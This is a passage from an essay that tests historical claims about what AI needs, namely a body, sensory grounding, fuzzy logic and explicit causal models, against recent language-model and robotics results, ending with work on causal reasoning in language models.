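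The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots* that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He suggested that researchers put their agents in operating systems and databases, which are real environments but much cheaper to experiment in. Developers now build AI agents that work in similar software environments.

### Three different claims

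People who say that intelligence needs contact with the world may mean any of three things.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| An intelligent system needs a body | An intelligent system that learned without controlling a body |
| An intelligent system needs sensory contact with the world, such as images or sound | An intelligent system that learned from text alone |
| A system cannot learn what words mean from text alone | A system that learned what words mean from text alone |

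Brooks made the most demanding claim, that intelligence requires a body. A network that learns from photographs could refute him without refuting the claim that intelligence requires sensory contact, because it has sensory contact but no body. A body lets a learner push things and see what happens, which photographs don't, although a learner can also find out a good deal about causes from passive data.

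In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that some basic symbols must get their meaning from the senses. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. Codebreakers can decipher an unknown ancient language because they already have a language tied to their own experience. Once those basic symbols have meaning, people can learn others from them, so someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from a description. Harnad was objecting to purely symbolic AI, and he suggested that neural networks could learn the basic categories.

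The text that language models learn from is richer than a dictionary, because it also records how things relate to each other. Relations alone can reveal a lot. Someone who has only a table of the distances between fifty towns can draw an accurate map of them, though it may be rotated or mirrored because distances don't determine orientation. Something similar seems to happen with colours. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models trained only on text had arranged colour words in a pattern that partly matched how people perceive the colours. This finding doesn't settle whether such a model knows what red looks like.

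### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see anything the islanders write about, but it is extremely good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one of them will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It manages small talk, and when the remaining islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can get away with vague praise. But then a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

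"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, such as what the speaker intends to communicate. It concludes that a system trained only on the form of language, which for a language model is text, has no way to learn meaning.

This claim combines a prediction with a definition. The prediction is that such a system will fail in a new situation that requires it to know what the words are about. This seemed right in 2020, when Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and got no useful advice. But later models trained only on text could give sensible advice about bears and sticks, and about combinations of objects that nobody was likely to have written about before. The octopus had read only the messages between two islanders, whereas these models were trained on survival guides and much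 of the rest of the internet. Much of the story's persuasive force comes from how little the octopus has read, but the conclusion is supposed to hold for any amount of text.

The definition is harder to refute. If meaning has to be a link to something outside language, an octopus that gives good advice about bears may still not understand what it is saying, and no behaviour could count against the claim. Piantadosi and Hill replied in 2022 that meaning cannot consist only of reference, and that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a language model could learn. Researchers could look inside a model for such relations, but finding them would not settle which definition of "meaning" is right. The claim that meaning cannot be learned from text alone is refuted if it is about performance, but too vague to score if it is about understanding in some further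 sense.

### Reasoning came before the laundry

Brooks expected reasoning to be the easy final step for a machine that could already get around, but language models learned to reason first. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model from January 2025, solved about four fifths of the problems in a hard American mathematics contest for school pupils. By November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) could list a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest and computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many leading models now train on images as well as text, so their latest results don't show what text alone can do. But the results from text-only models are enough to refute the claims about bodies and sensory contact for language, programming and a good deal of mathematics, the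 kinds of ability that Brooks thought would have to wait.

Language models are now learning to control bodies. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models operated a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano and at adding a number on an abacus. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

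Real robots show the same rapid but uneven progress. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by a company that evaluates robots, puts two language models at the top of its rankings, above every system designed specially for robots. But on the hardest tasks in one set of tests with real robots, the best language model fully finished only one in ten, and each success took about half an hour and $115. In another test of 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, the success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in the two months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

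Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's vision-language-action model of the same name, which takes in images and instructions and produces movements. In a trial on two Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in order with 96% success. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company did not disclose how many attempts the figure covers.

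Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already been trained. This division of labour looks a little like the one in Brooks's robot Allen, where one part of the system decided where to go and another handled the details of movement. In Anthropic's case, the controller gave the ability to control a body to a model that could already reason. Brooks would probably object to the comparison, since he wanted no central reasoner giving orders. He also didn't expect anyone to build the top layer first.

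### What models still fail to see

Brooks's ranking of which abilities are hard has held up much better than his claim about what intelligence requires. Kelly and colleagues assembled 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they got credit only for answering closely related versions of a question correctly every time, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers in the study, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

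The 73% describes mistakes on a test built from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often models misread pictures in general. However, other tests also suggest that models have trouble with pictures. The questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026) had to be solvable by people, and the best of eight models solved only 65.6% of them within three tries. In an example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), three leading models were asked whether two more books would fit on a shelf with visible gaps, and each answered no on all three attempts.

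Models sometimes do better than people in such comparisons. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of spatial question about real scenes, but people did better than all the standard models on simulated scenes. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

Poor vision in a machine that reasons well is evidence against the physical grounding hypothesis. If reasoning had to rest on perception, a system that miscounts coffee mugs should not be able to make progress on the equations of fluid flow. The errors also don't show that the system needs a body, since they are mistakes about still pictures that more or better training on pictures might fix. A weaker version of the claim is true: perceiving and handling physical things is hard, and skill with words does not automatically bring the ability to do it.

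### Does text contain its authors' experience?

A defender of grounding can answer that language models have had contact with the world through the people who wrote their training data, since those people had bodies. For example, a recipe warns about a hot pan handle because somebody once burned a hand on one, and a model trained on the recipe learns from that person's experience.

This is true, and it helps explain why learning from text works so well, but it doesn't support any of the original claims. Brooks said that a system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors, and he explicitly ruled out typed input. Harnad wanted meaning that belongs to the system itself and isn't borrowed from its users, so his account also excludes experience borrowed from authors. And if text carries enough experience for a reader without a body to learn from it, then a system can learn meaning from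 text alone, which Bender and Koller denied. They had already conceded that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of code from a collection of programs that includes tests stating what each program should output. Ordinary text is full of similar evidence, such as a recipe followed by complaints from people who tried it.

The defence therefore replaces the claim with a new one, that the training data must include the experience of someone with a body. Under this wider definition, a machine can have a body by proxy. The new claim could still be false, since a machine might one day become intelligent without learning from human records. But every language model already meets this requirement, so it gives no one a reason to build a robot.

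A more useful idea is that language models should be weakest at skills people can't easily put into words, because people write down only part of what they know. Hardly anyone writes down how firmly to grip a wet plate, for example. This fits the models' success with the abacus and their failure with the laundry. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a test that complicates the idea slightly. A model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly with both hands once someone told it to hold the handles. That advice was easy to put into words, and the model had surely read it somewhere, but it did not apply it until prompted.

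### Brooks on language models and touch

Brooks has remained sceptical. "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way," he said in an article by Samuel Greengard, reposted as *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*. That now looks too strong, because Playground found that language models with higher coding scores usually control robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across 21 models. But the newest top models do better than their coding scores predict, and Playground believes this is because their developers trained them specifically for robots. If so, Brooks could fairly say that the latest gains come from experience with robots, not from language.

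In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argued more narrowly that humanoid robots will not become dexterous by learning from video of people at work, because human hands depend on a rich sense of touch that video does not record. There is already evidence against a milder version of this idea. The designer of a set of challenges for humanoid robots told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. Robots from Physical Intelligence did both using cameras alone, after training on demonstrations in which a person operated the robot by remote control. These tasks are only a small part of what a human hand can do, so Brooks's claim about touch remains open.

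## The claim that human-level AI requires fuzzy logic

Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that AI researchers had built on the wrong logic. In ordinary logic, every statement is either true or false. "The room is cold" doesn't fit this rule, because no single temperature separates cold rooms from the rest. In 1965 Zadeh proposed fuzzy sets, to which things can belong to any degree between 0 and 1. Fuzzy logic extends the idea to statements, which can then be partly true. He later argued that machines could not reach human-level intelligence without methods like these.

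### A heater with two rules

Suppose an engineer decides that a room is fully cold at 15°C and fully comfortable at 20°C, and that in between it gradually becomes less cold and more comfortable. At 18°C the room is then cold to degree 0.4 and comfortable to degree 0.6. The engineer writes two rules for the heater:

- If the room is cold, run the heater at 80%.
- If the room is comfortable, run the heater at 20%.

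At 18°C both rules apply, each to the degree that its condition is true. The controller takes the weighted average, 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%. At 19°C the degrees are 0.2 and 0.8, so the heater drops to 32%. If "cold" had to be either true or false, the heater would jump from 80% to 20% at some cut-off temperature.

The 0.4 measures how well the word "cold" fits a room at 18°C. It is not a probability, because the thermometer gives the exact temperature and there is no hidden fact to be uncertain about.

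Between 15°C and 20°C, the two rules are exactly equivalent to a one-line formula in ordinary arithmetic, which starts at 80% and subtracts 12 percentage points for each degree above 15. The rules are easier to write and explain, especially when there are several inputs and the only expert is an operator who says things like "slightly too hot".

### From imprecise words to a fuzzy formalism

Zadeh (2008) argued in *Toward Human Level Machine Intelligence* that a machine with human-level intelligence would need two abilities that people have. One is the ability to talk, reason and decide using information that is imprecise, incomplete or only partly true. The other is the ability to do many things, such as parking a car, without measuring or calculating anything. Zadeh thought AI could not provide these abilities because its tools rested largely on two-valued logic and on probability theory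 built on it. He wanted to add what he called computing with words.

He had described the method in *From Computing with Numbers to Computing with Words* (Zadeh, 1999). A program translates each sentence into a constraint on some variable. "Most Swedes are tall", for instance, constrains the share of Swedes who are tall to fit the fuzzy set "most", to which 90% might belong fully and 60% only slightly. The program then derives new constraints with the rules of fuzzy logic and turns the result back into words. Zadeh acknowledged that identifying the variable and constraint a sentence expresses was a basic problem for the approach. That is a large part of understanding a sentence, so the method left much of the original difficulty unsolved.

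Zadeh supported his claim that AI needed fuzzy logic with a list of tasks that nobody could build a machine to do in 1999: driving in heavy traffic, translating as well as a human interpreter and summarising a non-trivial story. He observed that machines failed mostly at tasks that depend on perceptions, which are fuzzy, and succeeded where they could rely on measurements. He concluded that they needed a way to compute with perceptions.

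This argument infers what the formalism must be like from what the task is like, which doesn't follow. A digital photograph of fog consists of exact numbers, and a machine might likewise handle vague words well using exact calculations. An editorial in IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine (2018) repeated Zadeh's reasoning and concluded that an intelligent machine should "naturally" be able to deal with imprecise information as people do. It should, but that doesn't establish which mathematics will give it the ability. The list of failures is no stronger evidence than Newell and Simon's point that symbols had no successful competitors.

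### What fuzzy control achieved

Fuzzy logic did have successes, mostly in controlling machines such as cement kilns. Engineers began trying to run kilns by computer in the mid-1960s, using mathematical models. According to *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up*, a patent for a kiln control system, the results were "rather disappointing" and led to no commercial product. From the mid-1970s the Danish company F. L. Smidth tried fuzzy rules based on the instructions that human operators followed, and this worked well enough to sell. At one plant that installed a fuzzy system in spring 1982, early experience suggested a fuel saving of 3% to 4%.

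In Japan, *A Fuzzy Control for Train Automatic Stop Control* (Yasunobu, Miyamoto and Ihara, 1983) proposed using a skilled driver's rules to stop trains accurately and comfortably. By the early 1990s manufacturers were putting fuzzy controllers into cameras, camcorders and cars.

The computer scientist Charles Elkan doubted that fuzzy logic explained the success of fuzzy controllers. His article was published with replies from fuzzy researchers and others in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, 1994). He pointed out that the controllers in use typically had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20. Each rule went directly from sensor readings to a setting, without using another rule's conclusion. Engineers or learning algorithms then adjusted the numbers until the machine ran well, which is manageable in a small system where a small change has a small,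 local effect. Elkan thought these features explained the success, and that other numerical rule systems could have done the same job. Researchers had already used one such system to control a simulated spacecraft.

Hamid Berenji of NASA's Ames Research Center replied that the controllers need so few rules because they use fuzzy sets. Each fuzzy condition covers a wide range of readings, and the controller blends the rules for readings in between, as the heater does at 18°C. Elkan agreed that blending was an important advantage, but polynomials and neural networks can also approximate smooth functions as closely as needed. He added that the number of fuzzy rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

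Ebrahim Mamdani, who had pioneered fuzzy control in the 1970s, rejected most of Elkan's article but agreed that the applications didn't validate the theory. He compared fuzzy control to logic circuits, whose success doesn't show that Boole's logic is philosophically correct. This is a significant concession, because Mamdani had every reason to claim the credit. The kilns and cameras are good evidence that fuzzy rules help with some control problems, but very little evidence of what a machine would need to hold a conversation.

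Elkan expected fuzzy logic to run into trouble with longer chains of reasoning. In the simplest version of fuzzy logic, "A and B" is as true as the less true of the two, "A or B" is as true as the truer one, and "not A" is 1 minus the truth of A. In ordinary logic, "not (A and not B)" and "B, or neither A nor B" both mean "if A then B". But if A is true to degree 0.2 and B to degree 0.4, the first is true to degree 0.8 and the second to degree 0.6. Elkan proved that if the two must always match, only two degrees of truth are possible.

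Zadeh replied that this requirement implicitly brings back the law that "B or not B" is always completely true, which fuzzy logic deliberately rejects. He was right, so the theorem doesn't show that fuzzy logic contradicts itself, only that people who use it must give up some ways of rephrasing a rule that are safe in ordinary logic.

Elkan also searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers and found no expert system in regular use that handled uncertainty mainly with fuzzy logic. (Expert systems are programs that apply a large store of expert knowledge to tasks such as diagnosis.) Zadeh offered several examples, including the medical system Cadiag-2, but Elkan answered that papers on it described only clinical trials. In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk later rejected Elkan's sharp distinction between controllers and expert systems, but still thought fuzzy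 researchers had to show why anyone should use their logic for vagueness and uncertainty.

### The same argument for probability

Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) drew a different conclusion from the same words. Cheeseman took the many terms like "probably", "most" and "usually" in human reasoning to show that much of it is probabilistic, and declared that "probability is all that is needed". He regarded fuzzy logic as unnecessary at best, and thought people had invented it because they wrongly believed that a probability had to be a frequency, such as the share of coin tosses that land heads. He defined probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes a statement, given their evidence.

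Strictly speaking, "all that is needed" means only that probability is sufficient, but Cheeseman also argued that it is necessary. He relied on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Suppose someone measures the plausibility of statements with single numbers and accepts some modest requirements, such as that equivalent problems get equal answers and that making A more plausible makes "not A" less so. The numbers must then follow the rules of probability, perhaps after rescaling. Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise called probability the only satisfactory description of uncertainty. The engineer Yianni Attikiouzel went further in a reply to Elkan, writing that to build a machine that makes inferences as people do, "one must build the basic equations of probability theory into it".

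Cox's theorem is a serious argument about plausibility, but the heater's 0.4 isn't a degree of plausibility, a distinction that defenders of fuzzy logic made repeatedly. Probabilists can still give vague words a probabilistic meaning. Elkan suggested that the degree to which a height of 1.80 m is "tall" could be the probability that people would call someone of that height tall if they knew nothing else about the person. Since both camps could account for such words, the words alone could not show that either formalism was necessary.

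Probability eventually prevailed in AI. David Heckerman recalls in *Heckerthoughts* (2023) that when he joined Stanford's AI programme in the early 1980s, people told him very clearly that probability was not a good measure of uncertainty. AI researchers came to accept it over roughly the next six years.

Language models don't fully vindicate the researchers who favored probability over fuzzy logic. Developers train the models to give accurate probabilities for the next word, but they don't program them to reason about the world by applying the equations of probability to statements. *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI* (Zadeh, 1985) posed a problem that Zadeh thought conventional probability could not handle: if it is very likely that Mary is young, how likely is it that she is not very young? A current language model can discuss this sensibly, although nobody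 has given it a fuzzy set for "young" or a procedure for combining "very" with "likely".

### Zadeh's examples today

Zadeh was unusually specific about what conventional methods could not do, so his claim can be checked. In a 1994 interview with the magazine Dr. Dobb's, published as *An interview with Lotfi Zadeh, the father of fuzzy logic*, he said that nobody could write a program to summarise a book, and that there was "no way that we can conceive of doing that in the foreseeable future". He added that he did not believe traditional techniques had the power to solve problems of this kind. Language models now summarise whole books on request, though they sometimes get details wrong, as people do.

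The best models also translate ordinary prose between widely spoken languages about as well as professional translators, though they are weaker in languages with little written text to learn from. In a 2013 version of his 2008 paper, Zadeh wrote that no machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and that none was likely to in the foreseeable future. In 2025, Jones and Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. A longer test with expert judges would be harder to pass, but Zadeh did not specify one.

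He also listed driving in city traffic as a problem that numerical computing could not solve. Driverless taxis, which rely mainly on neural networks and numerical planning, now carry passengers in several cities. Kreinovich, Svitek and colleagues object in *Memories of the Future* that self-driving cars are in many situations several times less safe than an average human driver. Waymo, which runs the best-known driverless taxis, reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Whichever figure is more representative, the cars do drive themselves through city traffic. Zadeh's doubts about physical skill have held up better, given the robots that could not load a washing machine.

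These systems refute the claim that a machine needs fuzzy logic to translate, summarise or hold a conversation. The claim about human-level intelligence is still open, like the matching claim about symbols, but most of the examples that made it plausible are now evidence against it. Zadeh was partly right, since programs built from hand-written, two-valued rules never translated well and AI did need a different approach. But the approach that succeeded was to train large neural networks, and researchers were already working on neural networks when he wrote.

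Some fuzzy logic researchers accept this. Kreinovich and colleagues call the results of machine learning spectacular, and report that members of one fuzzy conference's programme committee seriously proposed giving its best paper award to a machine learning paper with practically nothing fuzzy in it. They now present fuzzy methods as an addition to machine learning, useful where data about people's preferences is scarce and where users want to follow the reasoning in words. The claim that fuzzy logic helps is much more plausible than the claim that human-level AI requires it. They note that car makers still use fuzzy logic in automatic transmissions, where the aim is a comfortable ride, and that it works well in rice cookers.

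### Are neural networks fuzzy already?

A defender of Zadeh could reply that neural networks succeeded because they share the basic idea of fuzzy logic, since their units take a range of values instead of being only on or off. The attention mechanism in a transformer even combines information the way the heater controller combines its two rules. It gives each earlier piece of text a weight between 0 and 1, makes the weights add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of the information from those pieces.

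This means giving up most of what Zadeh said AI was missing. Weighted averages are much older than fuzzy logic and require only ordinary arithmetic. Nobody tells the network which words its weights stand for or draws a curve showing where "cold" begins, and no step translates sentences into fuzzy constraints. Zadeh wanted AI to compute with words instead of numbers, but a language model turns words into numbers and computes with those. And if any quantity between 0 and 1 counts as fuzzy, so does a probability, and his complaint that AI relied on probability no longer makes sense.

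The defence therefore widens the definition of fuzzy logic, much as Rosenbloom widened the definition of a symbol to include the units of a network. Zadeh had already allowed for this in 1994, when he wrote that "any theory X can be fuzzified". He listed neural network theory among his examples and said that probability theory, once fuzzified, becomes part of fuzzy logic. His Berkeley colleague William Kahan complained that year, according to Dr. Dobb's, that fuzzy logic contained no claim anyone could refute. The complaint doesn't apply to Zadeh's forecasts about books and traffic, which were clear enough to test and turned out wrong, but it is a good objection to a version of fuzzy logic that includes every neural network.

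A narrower version of the defence is that a machine that understands language must be sensitive to degrees in some way, because anyone who uses the word "cold" competently has to treat 18°C as a borderline case and −10°C as a clear one. Researchers could test this by looking inside a language model for a quantity that rises smoothly as a described room gets colder and that affects which words the model chooses. Finding one would show that the model had learned something like a fuzzy set from text, without a designer building it in.

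## The claim that AI requires an explicit causal model

The computer scientist Judea Pearl did as much as anyone to bring probability into AI, but later came to think it was not enough. A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle back up won't stop the storm. The probabilities connecting readings to storms would be the same if the needle did cause the weather, so the information that it doesn't has to come from somewhere else. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) argued that machines need a causal model, a description of what affects what, and that they will never reach human-level intelligence by learning from data alone.

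The claims about symbols, bodies and fuzzy logic rested mostly on analogies and on the failures of rival methods. Pearl's claim starts from correct mathematics, but his inference from it to a conclusion about AI is flawed.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels.

- **Association** is about what seeing one thing tells us about another. A shop's records may show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.
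- **Intervention** is about what happens if we do something. The shop's owner may want to know what would happen to sales if the price of toothpaste doubled. Old records can mislead here, because past price rises may have had causes, such as a shortage, that also changed how people shopped.
- **Counterfactuals** are about what would have happened if something had been different. Joe left college after two years and earns a certain salary. What would he earn now if he had finished?

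In Pearl's notation, P(y | x) is the probability of y if we see x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if we force x to happen. A storm is likely if we see a low barometer reading, but no more likely than usual if we force the needle down.

### Two models with identical data

Suppose we have a long table of two variables, X and Y. In about half the rows both are 0, and in the rest both are 1. Here are two models that would produce it:

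- **Copying:** a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X.
- **Hidden coin:** a fair coin that we can't see sets both X and Y.

Each model gives "both 0" with probability 0.5 and "both 1" with probability 0.5, so more rows will never help us choose between them. If someone forces X to be 1, the models give different results. In the copying model, Y also becomes 1, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1. In the hidden-coin model, Y still depends on the coin, so the probability is 0.5. Any method that takes only the table as input, including a bigger neural network, must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one of them.

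Similarly, experimental results don't always determine the answers to counterfactual questions. If half the patients in both arms of a randomised drug trial survive, the drug may do nothing, or it may save the half who would otherwise die and kill the half who would otherwise live. Both possibilities would produce the same trial results. But a patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case, and would have lived without it in the second. No trial can settle which is true, since nobody can both take the drug and not take it.

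### The causal hierarchy theorem

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the causal hierarchy theorem. It concerns structural causal models, in which an equation sets each variable's value from its causes and from unobserved background factors. For almost every such model, complete information at one level of Pearl's hierarchy leaves some questions at the next level up unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

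When a model's variables depend on each other, associations are never enough to determine the effects of interventions. For any such model, Bareinboim and colleagues can build a second model in which one hidden factor sets every variable at once, as the hidden coin does. The second model predicts the same observations but different effects of interventions.

They also give a medical example that shows how badly observations can mislead. In an imaginary population, 74% of the patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. Doctors gave the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only people with a natural resistance to the disease had high blood pressure. The drug looked good because the people who took it were likely to survive anyway.

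Anyone who knows how the doctors chose their patients can get the right answer from the same records, by treating the two groups separately:

| Patients | Share of population | Survival with drug | Survival without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

Weighting each group by its share of the population gives 0.2375 × 100% + 0.7625 × 1.6% = 25% with the drug, and 0.2375 × 70% + 0.7625 × 30.7% = 40% without it. Choosing this calculation required causal knowledge, because the calculation would have been wrong if the drug had been what raised people's blood pressure.

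So causal inference is possible, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result. It implies only that causal inference requires something besides observations. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), two of the same researchers note that people usually meet this requirement by assuming that the true model belongs to a narrower class.

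A complete description of what can be observed in a system can leave out a lot of information about what interventions would do. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a family of systems in which a fixed-length description is enough to answer every question about observations, however many variables there are. For the same systems, answering every question about interventions requires a description whose length in bits grows with the square of the number of variables.

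### The step that the theorem does not cover

Pearl's argument about AI goes roughly like this:

1. Data about associations can't answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals.
2. A machine with human-level intelligence must be able to answer such questions.
3. Learning machines only fit functions to data about associations, whatever their design or objective.
4. So learning from data alone will not produce human-level intelligence.
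5. So developers must equip machines with causal models and the tools to reason with them.

Step 1 is the theorem, and step 2 is hard to dispute. Step 3 is a claim about what the data contain, which no theorem about causal models can establish. Step 5 also assumes that a learner has no other way to get what the observations lack. Pearl says that human-level AI needs "the symbiotic collaboration of data and models", but stops short of saying that a person has to write the model down. In the system he describes, though, the causal assumptions are an input, alongside the data and the question.

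A learner can get causal information in at least three other ways. One is to run experiments. In the coin example, it could force X to be 1 ten times and watch Y. If Y is 1 every time, the copying model is almost certainly right, because the chance of that under the hidden-coin model is 1 in 1,024. Pearl himself points out that children learn the effects of their actions through play.

A learner can also make general assumptions that fall well short of a causal model. The "no free lunch" theorems show that every learner needs some assumptions, but these can be as mild as a preference for simpler explanations. The last of the seven achievements Pearl credits to causal modelling is a set of methods that use mild assumptions to narrow down which causal models fit the data, sometimes far enough to answer causal questions.

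The other way is for the learner to read a report by someone who has already forced X to be 1 and recorded what happened to Y. Language models get an enormous amount of causal information this way, from medical trials, repair manuals and court judgments.

For a language model, the theorem still applies to the process that produced the text it was trained on. Nobody could work out from documents alone how people's writing would change if someone interfered with them. But most questions people ask a model are about the world the documents describe, and many of the documents contain the answer.

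### Pearl's change of mind

Pearl accepted much of this in an interview with his co-author Dana Mackenzie, reported in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023). He said he had been forced to reconsider his proof because he had not considered that the training text might contain causal information. When asked whether AI was still stuck at the level of association, he said this had changed, since text can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals.

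Pearl had tested ChatGPT on a favourite example, in which a captain signals, two riflemen fire, and a prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not fired. ChatGPT began by warning that it is dangerous to shoot people. After some prompting, it gave what Pearl called an A+ answer, that the second rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway.

Pearl gave up a claim about what learning machines could do, which defenders of a required ingredient rarely do so plainly. His framework is mathematics and didn't need to change. In the LessWrong discussion *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a commenter wrote that he had only reinterpreted machine learning to fit his framework, which is true of the framework but overlooks the claim he gave up. Wu and Yu also separate the claim from the framework in *Large Language Models and the Ladder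 of Causation*, where they argue that language models refuted Pearl's criticism of AI but that structural causal models are still valuable.

Pearl told Mackenzie that he still thought ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He predicted that it would not generalise, so someone who asked about inoculations, with the same causal structure as the firing squad, would have to prompt it again from scratch. This prediction has not held up. Current models answer such questions without help, such as whether a traveller who has had two vaccines, either of which is enough to prevent a disease, would have caught it if they had skipped the first.

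He also said that reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error, gets the machine to "level one and three-fourths". It can learn which of the chess moves it has tried work best, but not what an untried move or two actions together would do. He said it would need a causal model to predict those effects. He may be right, but the machine could learn such a model.

### Are language models causal parrots?

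Some researchers accept that language models answer causal questions correctly but deny that this is strong evidence of causal reasoning. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a scientist who infers from measurements on mountains that altitude affects temperature, whereas a language model can read this on Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a model gets a causal question right, it is reciting a relevant fact that its training text linked to the question. They describe this as a possible "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem.

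The paper's own definitions make its objection harder to state than it first appears. The paper counts a machine as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right causal fact, whatever the fact's source. A parrot that recites correctly passes that test. The paper also suggests that understanding means learning from measurements, which reading doesn't involve. But nearly everyone who knows that smoking causes cancer learned it from other people. If reading about other people's experiments can't produce understanding, then people don't understand most of the causal facts they know.

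The objection is more useful as a prediction. A system that only recites should fail when it encounters a causal structure that nobody has described to it.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested this with small neural networks trained to imitate an expert. Each round used a new causal system with five variables. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what changed, and was then told to make one of them as large as possible. During training, the network only learned to predict what the expert would do next and never experimented itself.

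In the training systems, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E. The network had to run its own experiments, discover this new link, and use it. It earned nearly the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simple shortcuts, such as following correlations or repeating the action that had produced the highest value so far.

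Another version had ten variables and a cue marking the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. In each puzzle, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and only one of these features determined which object earned a reward. The model could alter objects to find out which feature mattered, then had to use what it had learned. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the features ever mattered, and the test used the third. Chinchilla could solve these puzzles only if the examples came with explanations or written reasoning.

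A defender of Pearl could rightly say that the researchers supplied causal reasoning through the training data, because the expert knew how to experiment and plan. Lake and Baroni similarly supplied grammars through their practice languages. But nobody gave the finished network a model of the systems it was tested on. Lampinen and colleagues write, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational," since it can include the results of experiments that someone else ran.

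These were small systems with no feedback loops and few possible experiments, so the results are weak evidence about messy real problems. But they do refute the idea that a system trained on other people's experiments can only repeat its training data.

### Causal questions in practice

In 2023, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* reported that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat earlier algorithms on a range of standard causal tests. This doesn't rule out the parrot objection, because a model can do well by remembering causal facts, such as that altitude affects temperature. More recent benchmarks have found language models' causal reasoning uneven, according to *The Causal Description Gap*.

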